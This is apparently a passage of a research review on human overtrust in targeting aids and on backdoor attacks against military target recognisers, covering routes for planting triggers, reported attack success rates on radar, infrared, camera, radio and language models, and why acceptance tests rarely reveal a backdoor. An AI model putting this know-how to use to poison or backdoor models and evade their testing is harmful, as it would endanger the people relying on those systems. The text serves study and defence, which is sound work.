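Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the evidence much harder to recover. Their participants played the operator of an armed drone, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, every one with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to choose from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant chose again and then decided, with no time limit, whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

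When the robot disagreed with them, 135 participants in a laboratory reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and 423 participants online did so 67.3 per cent of the time. In the laboratory, first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. The robot's advice was random, so when it contradicted participants, who were usually right, it was usually wrong. Participants couldn't discover this because they never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

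The robot's appearance made little difference. People followed a life-sized humanoid in the room about as often as its image on a screen. Online, people still reversed their answer 65.1 per cent of the time when a plain machine disagreed with them in a text box. People's confidence in their own answers mattered more. In the laboratory, initial confidence averaged 66 out of 100 among those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed and 49 among those who changed it.

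Reversal rates were near 60 per cent among Holbrook's participants and one in ten among the cadets. The gap may reflect differences in the samples and in the evidence people had when the advice arrived. A cadet could look at the wing again, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a doubtful memory. A crew looking at a radar symbol is probably somewhere in between, since it can compare the track's speed and height with the label but cannot see the aircraft.

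Holbrook and colleagues also found that people who had first seen civilians were less willing to reverse their judgment than people who had first seen enemies. People may therefore resist a false "hostile" label more than a false "harmless" one, at least when they are volunteers who feel no threat to themselves. The researchers note that their task does not resemble real military procedures, so their percentages are not estimates for drone crews.

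*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) reports one of two older experiments that put the aid on a rifle. Twelve military police soldiers fired live rounds at pop-up targets, ten hostile and five friendly in each scenario, which they could tell apart by camouflage pattern. They wore goggles of varying darkness, and the aid was right either 100 or 60 per cent of the time. The aid's reliability and the goggles' darkness both had statistically clear effects on how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged, and each altered the effect of the other. Neither clearly affected how many hostile targets they missed, and the aid caused no practical delay. The sample was very small and the targets could not shoot back, but the participants were serving soldiers using real weapons.

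*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes experiments that Canada's defence research agency ran in a modified computer game. In one, 24 subjects, mostly civilians, guarded a checkpoint as simulated soldiers walked past one at a time. Subjects shot fewer friends when a light on the rifle identified friendly soldiers, and also when a handheld map showed where friends were. In a second experiment, with another 24 subjects, the map ran ten seconds late. Shots at friends rose sharply, whether or not the researchers had warned subjects about the delay. The warning told them that the map was out of date but not where each friend now stood. People who know that an aid has a fault still need some other way to judge the target in front of them.

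### Sensitivity and willingness to say "hostile"

An error count mixes two things that signal detection theory separates. Sensitivity is how well a person or machine can tell hostile targets from friendly ones. The threshold, or response bias, is how much evidence they want before they say "hostile". Let *H* be the share of hostile targets that they call hostile, and *F* the share of friendly targets that they wrongly call hostile. The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. Then:

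sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A threshold of zero favours neither answer, a positive one demands more evidence for "hostile", and a negative one demands less.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, used these measures to study automatic target recognition. Seventy adults, nearly all students, looked for mines in sonar images with help from a simulated recogniser. One version raised a false alarm on 12 per cent of the images without a mine and missed 22 per cent of the mines. The other raised a false alarm on 24 per cent and missed 10 per cent. Both were right 83 per cent of the time, with a *d′* of about 2.0, so a buyer who compared only accuracy or sensitivity could not tell them apart. Their thresholds work out at about +0.2 and −0.3 respectively.

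The best threshold depends on how common hostile targets are and on what each mistake costs. The rule is to say "hostile" only when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to come from a hostile target as from a friendly one, where

*β* = (friendly targets ÷ hostile targets) × (cost of engaging a friend ÷ cost of missing a hostile)

and, for bell-shaped evidence, the best threshold is *c* = ln *β* ÷ *d′*. Suppose an identifier with a *d′* of 2 faces 10,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile.

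| Threshold *c* | Conditions for which it is best | Hostiles engaged, out of 100 | Friends engaged, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half of all tracks are hostile; both errors cost the same | 84 | 1,571 |
| 2.30 | One track in 100 is hostile; both errors cost the same | 10 | 5 |
| 0.80 | One track in 100 is hostile; missing a hostile costs 20 times as much | 58 | 356 |

The same person or software would engage five friends or more than 1,500, depending only on the threshold. An identifier tuned on an even mix of friends and enemies, then used where almost all aircraft are friendly, would produce the first row. The second row is also a poor result, because the identifier lets 90 hostiles through, and no threshold can reduce that number without engaging more friends. Adding evidence can. If a second, independent source with the same sensitivity joins the first, their combined *d′* is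 about 2.8, and the best threshold when both kinds of error count equally engages 42 hostiles and 12 friends.

Most of the experiments use a fairly even mix of targets and non-targets. Mines appeared in half of Knocton's images, so when the recogniser with fewer false alarms marked a mine, it was right 87 per cent of the time. Had mines appeared in one image in 100, the same recogniser would have been right 6 per cent of the time. An operator needs to know this share, the positive predictive value, to judge a "hostile" label, and it can fall sharply when real targets are rare, even if the machine is unchanged. Patriot crews shown the label "anti-radiation missile" in 2003 were in this position. Laboratory volunteers who accept a label most of the time may be behaving sensibly for the mix they were given.

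### The clock and tiredness

The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of time pressure alone. In the aircraft task, people had 7 seconds in the harder rounds instead of 10, but those rounds also hid one feature completely and always came after the easier ones. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. It is unclear how much of this increase was due to the shorter time and how much to the missing feature. An experiment could separate the two effects by varying the time limit and the visible features independently.

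In 2004 Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, described an experiment on redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight towards urgent new targets. People who received a single computer recommendation made worse decisions when it was wrong than people who had less automated help. Like real targeting, the task was done under time pressure, but participants were choosing which missile to send, not judging whether the target was friendly. Holbrook and colleagues show that people can overtrust an aid without time pressure, since their participants gave way in most cases even with unlimited time. Time pressure probably does harm by preventing people from looking for other evidence, so extra time would have helped little if they had nothing else to consult.

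*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people searching for undersea threats, reports that automatic cues gave participants no advantage when they were alert. As participants using the cues tired, their detection did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. This would weaken any safeguard that relies on operators asking for help when they feel unsure.

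### Why well-judged trust fails against a backdoor

Designers usually aim for calibrated trust, in which people rely on an aid about as much as its performance deserves. People have to build that trust from experience, since they can rarely inspect how the aid works. The review *Trust in automation* (2004) argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, modelled people as learning from past instances whether to rely on a drone-search assistant.

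A backdoored aid usually performs well on the past cases from which an operator learns how far to trust it. If one input in 1,000 carries the trigger, an aid that is right on 95 per cent of ordinary inputs and nearly always wrong on triggered ones has an average reliability of 94.9 per cent. A perfectly calibrated operator would trust it almost as much as an otherwise identical clean aid, and would be right to do so on nearly every target. On a triggered target, the same trust would lead the operator to accept the wrong answer. More experience with the aid makes this worse, because each correct label gives the operator another reason to accept the next one.

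The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, and for ordinary errors they are right, since testing is a good reason for confidence. But a backdoored classifier could pass the same tests without anyone exaggerating its record, and the cadets' trust in testing would then make them more likely to follow its wrong advice.

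High reliability may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of overtrust with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The advisers in the aircraft and drone experiments were wrong about half the time, which a suspicious participant might have sensed even without feedback. People using an aid that had been right for months would have no such clue. The experiments could therefore underestimate overtrust in a backdoored aid, although trained crews with other sensors might do better than the volunteers did.

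Researchers usually make an aid's errors random, so the error rate is all a participant can usefully learn about them. A backdoor trigger instead concentrates errors on particular targets. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, noted that many failures of real automation are systematic, and designed an experiment with 60 command-and-control teams around that observation. An operator can learn to distrust an aid in fog or at long range if it regularly fails there. This learning requires several failures and some feedback, but an attacker may need only one failure.

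Raising the threshold for accepting a label does little against a backdoor. A higher threshold removes labels based on weak evidence, where ordinary errors tend to occur. But a trigger can make a backdoored classifier report strong evidence for the attacker's label, and a threshold high enough to reject that label would also reject real hostiles.

The errors discussed so far are what Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong guidance. An error of omission occurs when someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. A backdoor that hides enemy vehicles would cause errors of omission. The aircraft experiment could not measure these, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. An operator who searches only where the software has drawn a box has no chance to disagree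 when it misses a vehicle.

### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore aids that are right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. At first glance, the cadets did this often. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice.

These figures almost certainly overstate the problem. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the design should yield about 524 rounds with advice, and the researchers counted 516. They therefore seem to have included nearly every round with AI advice, whether or not the advice differed from the cadet's answer. A cadet who was already right, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. A rough correction is possible. The advice was right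 in about 258 of the rounds, and cadets switched to it in about 29. If they were already right 77 per cent of the time, only about 59 of those 258 rounds offered a mistake to correct, and cadets corrected about half of them. They would then have accepted helpful advice about five times as often as harmful advice, as one would expect if disagreement made them look at the aircraft again.

Frequent false alarms can also lead people to reject an aid, which is called the "cry-wolf" effect. After practice, Knocton and colleagues' participants were slightly worse at finding mines with the more false-alarm-prone recogniser than with none. They would have lost no accuracy by ignoring it, because they were right 84 per cent of the time on their own and it was right 83 per cent. Rejecting an aid is a mistake only when the aid is more accurate than the person or uses different information.

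In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, no participant with a robot adviser described following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These are people's explanations of their own choices, and few people would write that they had simply obeyed a machine. Holbrook's participants, by contrast, changed their answers in a setting where the researchers could count the changes.

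Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of harmful rejection, in which the ship's system correctly identified an airliner and the crew overrode it. The Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim. The ship's computers had the airliner's correct altitude and speed, but they had not identified it as civilian, so the crew had no such identification to reject.

General distrust of the aid would be a poor defence against a backdoor. If operators who are right 80 per cent of the time on their own ignored an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time, they would make about 1,500 extra mistakes over 10,000 targets and avoid about eight of the ten that the trigger would have caused. An attacker may choose those ten to do the most damage, but ignoring the aid is still worse than using it unless somebody has specific grounds for suspicion.

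### Remedies that researchers have tried

The longest-studied measure is telling people how reliable the aid is. In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 people a simulated rifle-mounted aid and told half of them its reliability. Those who were told adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately as the reliability changed. In 2011 Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that people relied on an aid more appropriately when one symbol on the display combined the target's identity with the aid's reliability than when the two appeared separately. Both experiments used simulated combat, and neither used an aid that failed in response to a trigger.

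Knocton and colleagues found that disclosing the false-alarm rate had a similar benefit with sonar. Participants who did not know the rate became more willing to report mines when the recogniser did. Those who knew it kept a steadier threshold and trusted the recogniser more, but they were no better at telling mines from rocks. For a backdoored aid, an accurate display would show the high average reliability, which would encourage users to accept its answers. A figure calculated for each target could help, but only if it fell when the trigger appeared, and a backdoored model may assign high confidence to its wrong answer.

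An aid with an "unknown" output does not have to label every target friendly or hostile. With a *d′* of 2, suppose the software scores the evidence for each target on the same scale as *c*, where zero favours neither answer. It labels a target "hostile" only when the score is above +1, "friendly" only when it is below −1, and "unknown" in between. The share of friends labelled hostile falls from 16 per cent to 2 per cent, but about 48 per cent of all targets come back as unknown, and a person has to sort them out. This works well when there are few targets but poorly during a mass attack. The effect also depends on how people interpret the lack of an identification. Bryant and Smith's subjects leaned towards holding fire with the rifle light, which stayed dark for anyone it did not recognise, and towards shooting with the map, on which an empty space could look like proof of an enemy. An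 "unknown" band offers little protection against a backdoor, because the trigger produces a definite label.

Asking people for a judgement before showing them the advice makes them look at the target for themselves, which should give some protection against wrong advice. The cadets, the public and Holbrook's participants all answered first. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice at once, so they cannot show how much the order helped. It was not enough, since Holbrook's participants had little confidence in their first answers and abandoned them in most cases when the robot disagreed.

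Holbrook and colleagues propose stronger versions, such as requiring people to think before the advice appears, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. These measures have not been tested on lethal decisions, and a compulsory pause would be hard to accept with a missile a minute away.

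In all of these experiments, the person who made the first judgement also decided whether to give it up. Software could instead record that judgement and the aid's answer, and hold fire whenever they differed until someone with a different sensor or a separate list of friendly movements had checked the target. The experiments did not test this. A label produced by a backdoor trigger would then lead to a shot only if it matched the judgement of someone who had not seen it. The check would delay firing on every ordinary disagreement, including those where the aid was right and the target was about to fire.

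## Experiments that plant triggers in target recognisers

In the experiments on people, researchers decided when the aid would be wrong. Other researchers have planted triggers in recognition software to test how reliably an attacker could do the same. *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, started this work in 2017 with tampered image classifiers, one of which mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. According to Abbasi and colleagues, tampering with a few training images made the attack succeed almost every time and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images. In most later experiments, researchers likewise play the attacker, train a tampered model and an untampered one, and compare them.

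### How a backdoor gets into a model

Corrupting the training data takes less access than any other way of planting a backdoor. The attacker adds or alters some training examples, and usually their labels, without touching the training process. Developers who buy labelled images from contractors or gather them from public sources are exposed to this attack. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* that checking such images is expensive, because one frame may contain many labelled objects and a few tampered labels look like careless work.

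Gaining access to a dataset that an organisation has already stored is harder. Salmi and Bogucka (2026) write in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* that this is often impractical in a well-defended network, where monitoring may reveal the intrusion and staff may then restore a clean copy.

An attacker who tampers with a pretrained model needs no access to the buyer's data. Developers often take a general model that somebody else trained and train it further on their own images. The attacker has to publish the general model or alter the copy that the developer downloads, and the backdoor has to survive the further training. Abbasi and colleagues describe experiments in which the backdoor survived. The researchers put it into an image encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers for later stages, and the models they built on that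 encoder inherited it.

An untrustworthy supplier has the most access. A company hired to train an army's recogniser can alter the data and the training procedure, and the army sees only the finished product. An insider at an honest company, or an intruder in its computers, could do the same. Some organisations train a shared model jointly without pooling their data, which gives each some influence over the result. Abbasi and colleagues also describe laboratory attacks on the memory of the computer that runs a model, which require access to the hardware after delivery. Some of these attacks changed a single bit.

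Ma and colleagues compared three of these routes on one task, hiding a person from a detector, which is software that locates and names objects in a picture. Tampered data alone was enough for three of their four detectors, with success above 98 per cent in most kinds of scene. The attack worked on the fourth only when the researchers also controlled the training, and success then averaged up to 94 per cent. They tried the third route, a pretrained model, on one detector, and success averaged 78 per cent.

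### What the two measures count

The meaning of clean accuracy and attack success rate depends on which pictures the tester counts. For example, a recogniser might label vehicles friendly or hostile, and an attacker might want it to label friendly vehicles hostile. The tester has pictures of 1,000 friendly and 1,000 hostile vehicles and can show the recogniser each picture with or without the trigger.

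| Model | Pictures shown | Labelled friendly | Labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 1,000 friendly, no trigger | 950 | 50 |
| Untampered | 1,000 hostile, no trigger | 40 | 960 |
| Tampered | 1,000 friendly, no trigger | 948 | 52 |
| Tampered | 1,000 hostile, no trigger | 41 | 959 |
| Tampered | 1,000 friendly, with trigger | 60 | 940 |
| Tampered | 1,000 hostile, with trigger | 10 | 990 |

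The untampered model labels 1,910 of 2,000 clean pictures correctly (95.5 per cent), and the tampered model labels 1,907 correctly (about 95.4 per cent). With the trigger, the tampered model labels 940 of 1,000 friendly vehicles hostile, an attack success rate of 94 per cent. Including hostile vehicles would inflate the rate to 96.5 per cent, because labelling a hostile vehicle hostile is not an attack. The tampered model also labels 52 friendly vehicles hostile without the trigger, so the trigger adds 888 false labels. A careful tester would also show the triggered pictures to the untampered model, because a mark that covers part of a vehicle might confuse any recogniser.

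Attack success is harder to count for detectors because they can report two labels for one object. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found that earlier experiments had counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's label appeared, even if the correct label appeared too. When they repeated one of these attacks on photographs of real traffic signs, one detector reported the attacker's label for 80 per cent of the signs and the correct label for 81 per cent, so at least 61 per cent must have received both. In a targeting system, the harm would depend on which label the software passed on. A display that showed both would at least warn the crew of a conflict.

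### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Most published research on recognising vehicles in these images uses MSTAR, a public dataset from the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The usual version covers ten vehicle types, with 2,814 training images and 2,503 test images.

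In *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated ten organisations training one MSTAR model together. With the ordinary method of combining their work, clean accuracy was 95.0 per cent without an attack, 92.1 per cent when one of the ten tampered throughout the training, and 86.7 per cent when five did. In separate runs, where each organisation held an uneven mix of vehicles, one tampering participant made the model give the attacker's label to 85 per cent of triggered images, and three raised this to 99 per cent. The attack had similar success on a dataset of six types of ship. A defence proposed in the paper cut the single participant's success rate from 85 per cent to about 3 per cent.

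A drop from 95.0 to 92.1 per cent means about 198 errors on the test images instead of 126. A buyer would notice this if they had an untampered model for comparison, but otherwise would probably think 92 per cent was a good result. Larger conspiracies succeeded more often but also did more visible damage to ordinary accuracy.

*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) reports cruder tampering, on eight MSTAR types. The untampered model classified 99.05 per cent of clean test images correctly. The model trained on tampered images managed only 82.18 per cent, a drop any buyer ought to notice, but it scored 99.86 per cent on test images with the same tampering. A buyer whose test images came from the same corrupted source as the training images would therefore have seen nothing wrong, so test images protect a buyer only if they are collected separately.

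Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, report that their attack outperformed five earlier ones on six types of neural network, using MSTAR and a set of ship images. This suggests that the weakness is not limited to one network design.

These experiments may reveal little about battlefield radar, because MSTAR is easy. Each image shows a single vehicle in the centre. Milligan (2026) argues in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* that such features make the problem artificially simple. In Milligan's preliminary tests on a newer dataset, modest shifts and rotations of the target substantially reduced accuracy. A trigger learned from such images may be as fragile as everything else the model has learned. But if a recogniser makes many ordinary errors in the field, investigators also have less reason to suspect that a backdoor caused any one of them.

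MSTAR also cannot reproduce the error that leads to friendly fire, mistaking a friendly vehicle for an enemy one. Nine of its ten vehicles are Soviet designs and the tenth is a bulldozer, so a successful attack usually makes the model mistake one Soviet vehicle for another. The ship experiments likewise concern a ship's type, not its nationality.

### Infrared and overhead cameras

*Physical Backdoor* (2024), an early experiment on infrared detectors, used three detectors and two public sets of road scenes, with 13,460 and 7,521 images. With triggers added to the image files, the detectors reported between 82 and 98 per cent of the affected cars as people. The researchers then tested a real object as the trigger, using an infrared camera in a car park and at a road junction. There the attack succeeded in 94 to 98 per cent of cases, whether the aim was to have cars reported as people or missed.

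The success rates in these physical tests are high partly because the tests were narrow. The researchers made the car-park recordings with and without the trigger on the same driving route, and the air temperature was about 30 degrees in both places. The results show that a real object can activate a backdoor in an infrared detector, but not that it would do so in winter, in rain or at another site. The researchers also planted triggers designed to work only under a set condition. In the car park, these succeeded 96 to 98 per cent of the time when the condition held and 6 to 9 per cent when it did not. Someone who found the object and showed it to the detector when the condition did not hold might therefore see nothing unusual.

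Ma and colleagues ran the most extensive filmed tests, using ordinary cameras. The trigger was an ordinary garment bought online, and the tampered detectors were meant to overlook whoever wore it. Accuracy on images without the trigger barely changed across 20 everyday categories, and in some cases rose. The researchers filmed 19 clips indoors and outdoors, some with ten or more people in view. Distance and lighting affected the results most, because they determined how well the camera captured the trigger. When the wearer turned away and the whole trigger was no longer in view, the detector found the person normally.

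The effective sample is closer to the number of clips than to the total of about 11,800 frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and 17 of the clips together last only about 190 seconds. Nobody stood much more than 10 metres from the camera, and the clips covered dim light, backlight and bright sun but not rain, fog or dust.

*CIS-BA* (2025) reports similar results from other filmed scenes. The attack fooled two detectors nearly every time in four videos, and only about 5 per cent less often in two videos shot from more extreme angles and longer distances.

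There is less evidence on overhead cameras. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), a survey, describes the first backdoor study of satellite-image classifiers. The survey illustrates such attacks with pictures from a public land-use collection, which differ considerably from images of military targets such as tanks. In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) came closer to the military case by using traffic signs and vehicles that they filmed from cars and drones.

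### Radio signals

Armed forces also identify things by their radio emissions, partly by working out a signal's modulation, the way it encodes information in a radio wave. Salmi and Bogucka simulated a backdoored classifier for 11 kinds of modulation. Its accuracy on signals without the trigger stayed within about 2 per cent of an untampered model's, and it gave about 95 per cent of triggered signals the attacker's label. The attack's success rate stayed above 92 per cent over a wide range of noise levels.

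They call the attack physical because it alters signals before anyone records them, so an attacker would not need to break into a stored dataset. But the signals, the transmitter and the radio channel were all simulated. The simulated attacker also changes the labels on the tampered signals and trains the model on them, which still takes a good deal of access, so their objection to attacks on stored data partly applies to their own attack.

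The table lists the main results. For detectors, the accuracy column gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 that also penalises missed objects and false detections. Dunnett and colleagues use a stricter version than Ma and colleagues do, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Experiment | Task | Clean accuracy, before and after (%) | Success with digital or simulated triggers (%) | Success with physical objects (%) |
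|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, one participant in ten tampering | Radar images, 10 vehicle types | 95.0 → 92.1 | 85 | Not tested |
| *Physical Backdoor*, one detector | Infrared images, cars read as people | Cars: 82.5 → 80.8 | 97 | 94–98, at two sites |
| Ma and colleagues, one detector | Camera images, people hidden, 20 categories | 86.2 → 86.1 | Not the aim of the test | 83–100, depending on the clip |
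| Dunnett and colleagues, one detector | Camera images, traffic signs hidden | 58.5 → 56.4 | 94 | 60 |
| Salmi and Bogucka | Radio signals, 11 kinds of modulation | Within about 2 of the original | About 95 | Not tested |

### How realistic the attacks are

Some researchers stress how easily physical triggers fail. Doan and colleagues found that the usual method of adding the trigger digitally to training images works on simple classifiers but did not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors with a trigger in one part of the picture and then moved it to 144 other positions. The attack's average success rate was about 4 per cent, though close to the original position it ranged from 13 to 51 per cent, depending on the trigger's size. Success also fell when the trigger was larger or smaller than in training.

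Similarly, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues write in *MOBA* that digital triggers often fail against laser scanners in the real world because they ignore how different materials reflect the laser. Radar echoes also depend on material and shape, so the high success rates on MSTAR may overstate how well triggers work in the real world, though the radar experiments did not test this.

Range is another obstacle. In a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a mark half a metre wide covers about 90 pixels at 10 metres but only about one at a kilometre. A gunner's sight zoomed in to a one-degree view would raise the count at a kilometre to about 55, so distance alone does not rule out an attack. But success at 10 metres may not carry over to the distances at which tanks and aircraft fire.

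Physical triggers are also awkward to use because, as *FIGhost* (2025) notes, they affect every target once in place, the attacker cannot easily choose when they take effect, and somebody has to go back to remove them. These problems add to the difficulty of getting a trigger onto friendly equipment, but they matter less to an attacker hiding their own vehicles.

Other researchers consider the threat practical, and some of the same papers support them. Liu and colleagues then built an attack that depends much less on the trigger's size and position, and Doan and colleagues reported a method that works with physical objects. Dunnett and colleagues blame much of the earlier weakness on poor methods. Their attack hid 60 to 85 per cent of physical signs, depending on the detector, compared with 93 to 98 per cent of signs with digital triggers. Each group had an interest in showing that its new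 attack worked, but they also tested older attacks and often found them weaker than first reported. Published papers therefore seem to overstate how well their attacks work, though the best available attack keeps improving.

The supply chain is the other reason to take the threat seriously. Dunnett and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the training procedure, arguing that developers often outsource training, rent cloud computers or start from models obtained elsewhere. A supplier may also know what sensor the customer uses. One tampered base model could reach many customers, although the 78 per cent that Ma and colleagues measured suggests that some of the effect is lost in the transfer.

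Much of the disagreement depends on how much access the attacker has. Results vary greatly when the attacker does not control the training. One data-only attack that Dunnett and colleagues tested hid 70 per cent of physical signs from one detector and 0.5 per cent from another, so an outsider who does not know which detector an army uses could not rely on it. Fragility is less reassuring when the supplier is hostile, because the filmed tests show that a tampered detector can respond to an ordinary object through changes of angle and light. Laboratory experiments cannot establish how many suppliers are hostile, which is a question for intelligence services.

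The experimenters made the attack easier in other ways. They chose the model, tampered with the data when no one was checking for it, and usually tested on images much like those in training. Most also tested the recogniser alone, whereas a weapon would have a tracker that follows an object over many frames, and perhaps a second sensor, IFF and a crew.

The tracker alone could change the result considerably, and the effect would depend on the attacker's aim. Suppose a trigger works on 60 per cent of frames and each frame is independent of the others. A trigger meant to hide a vehicle would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of hiding it for ten frames in a row, while one meant to produce a false "hostile" label would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of doing so in at least one of the ten. Real frames resemble one another, so the difference would be smaller. Still, software that needs a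 steady label over many frames would be harder to fool into firing than software that acts on one.

Published experiments have tested tampered recognisers on their own, mostly with civilian objects at short range. None has planted a trigger in a fielded weapon and measured what its crew then did, though armed forces may have run such tests in secret.

### Language and vision-language models

A targeting system may also use a language model to summarise reports, or a vision-language model to answer questions about images. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it from the public internet, so an outsider may be able to tamper with the training data without breaking into any computer system. The trigger could also be a phrase in a report, which, unlike a visual trigger, would not be affected by distance, weather or a poor camera angle.

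An attacker may need very little tampered data to plant a backdoor. In October 2025 Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 tampered documents planted a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If a fixed number is enough, collecting more clean data gives no protection. Before this, it was natural to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models safer.

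The image experiments do not settle whether the share or the number of tampered images matters for target recognisers. In *Physical Backdoor*, cutting the share to a twentieth lowered the attack's success rate from 98 to 53 per cent, but the training set stayed the same size, so the number fell too. Separating the two effects would require adding clean images while keeping the number of tampered ones constant.

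The language-model result is also limited to a trigger that made the models produce gibberish, which a crew would notice at once. A useful attack on targeting would have to make a model write a plausible but false report, for example by leaving out that friendly troops are in a building. It is unclear whether so few documents could teach a model such specific behaviour, or whether the behaviour would survive the further training that developers do before release.

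There is even less evidence on vision-language models. *FIGhost* notes that researchers have done little work on physical backdoors in them. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack in which a single alteration, added to any picture, set off a chosen behaviour in one such model. The attacker needed no access to the model's training. By the definitions used here, the attack is closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor, and securing the supply chain would not prevent it.

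A vision-language model can describe an image and give reasons for its answer, but it is an independent check on a classifier's label only if the two models have different origins. If developers built both on the same pretrained image encoder, one backdoor in that encoder could cause errors in both, and the crew would take their agreement as confirmation.

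## Testing a classifier for a hidden trigger

An army that buys a target recogniser can test it on pictures the supplier has never seen and reject it if it makes too many errors. This measures clean accuracy well, but it would rarely reveal a backdoor.

### What an acceptance test can rule out

The rule of thumb that *n* trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3 ÷ *n* comes from a short calculation. If a recogniser's true failure rate were *p*, its chance of making no mistakes on *n* test pictures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

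(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a recogniser labels all 10,000 test pictures correctly, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by 10,000, or 0.03 per cent. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit applies only to pictures like those in the test. A recogniser could mislabel every vehicle with a certain marking and still get a perfect score, with the same 0.03 per cent limit, if no test picture showed that marking.

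A trigger might turn up in the test by luck. If it occurs in one picture out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 pictures has a 9.5 per cent chance of including it at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

Even if one picture in the test set contains the trigger, the tester still has to notice the error it causes. A recogniser that gets 2 per cent of ordinary pictures wrong will make about 200 errors in a test of 10,000 pictures. The trigger would raise that total to about 201, but chance alone moves it by about 14 in either direction from one test set to the next.

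A larger test would help little. The tester would need about 300,000 pictures for a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once, and would then have about three triggered errors among 6,000 ordinary ones. Somebody would have to go through all these errors and notice that a few had something in common. If the attacker picked an object that does not occur in ordinary pictures, no test of this kind would include it.

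Testers could add possible triggers to the pictures, but there are too many to try them all. A patch of eight by eight pixels, each black or white, has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, and a computer checking a million a second would need more than half a million years. A backdoor often responds to patterns close to its trigger, so the tester would not need an exact match. But the trigger could also be a colour, a texture or an everyday object, and nobody can list all of those.

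Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of tampering. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers that propose defences. Nearly 60 per cent of the defences work on a finished model, 33 per cent during training, and fewer than 5 per cent on the data beforehand. The published scores probably overstate how well the defences work, because researchers tested over 73 per cent of them on handwritten digits or tiny pictures of everyday things, and almost never tested any against an attacker who knew about the defence. When Abad and colleagues re-tested a selection on harder pictures and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse.

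### Screening the training data

Anyone who holds the training data can check it for tampering. Screening software compares examples that share a label and flags those that differ from the rest for people to inspect. An army can use this method if it trains its own classifier on pictures from contractors, but usually not if it buys a finished model, because the supplier keeps the data.

Some tampering is hard to screen for. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of an American research programme on backdoors, describes attacks in which every tampered example keeps its correct label, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the tampering. In other attacks, the trigger is something already in the pictures, such as a red car, and the attacker changes only labels, so searching for altered pictures doesn't help.

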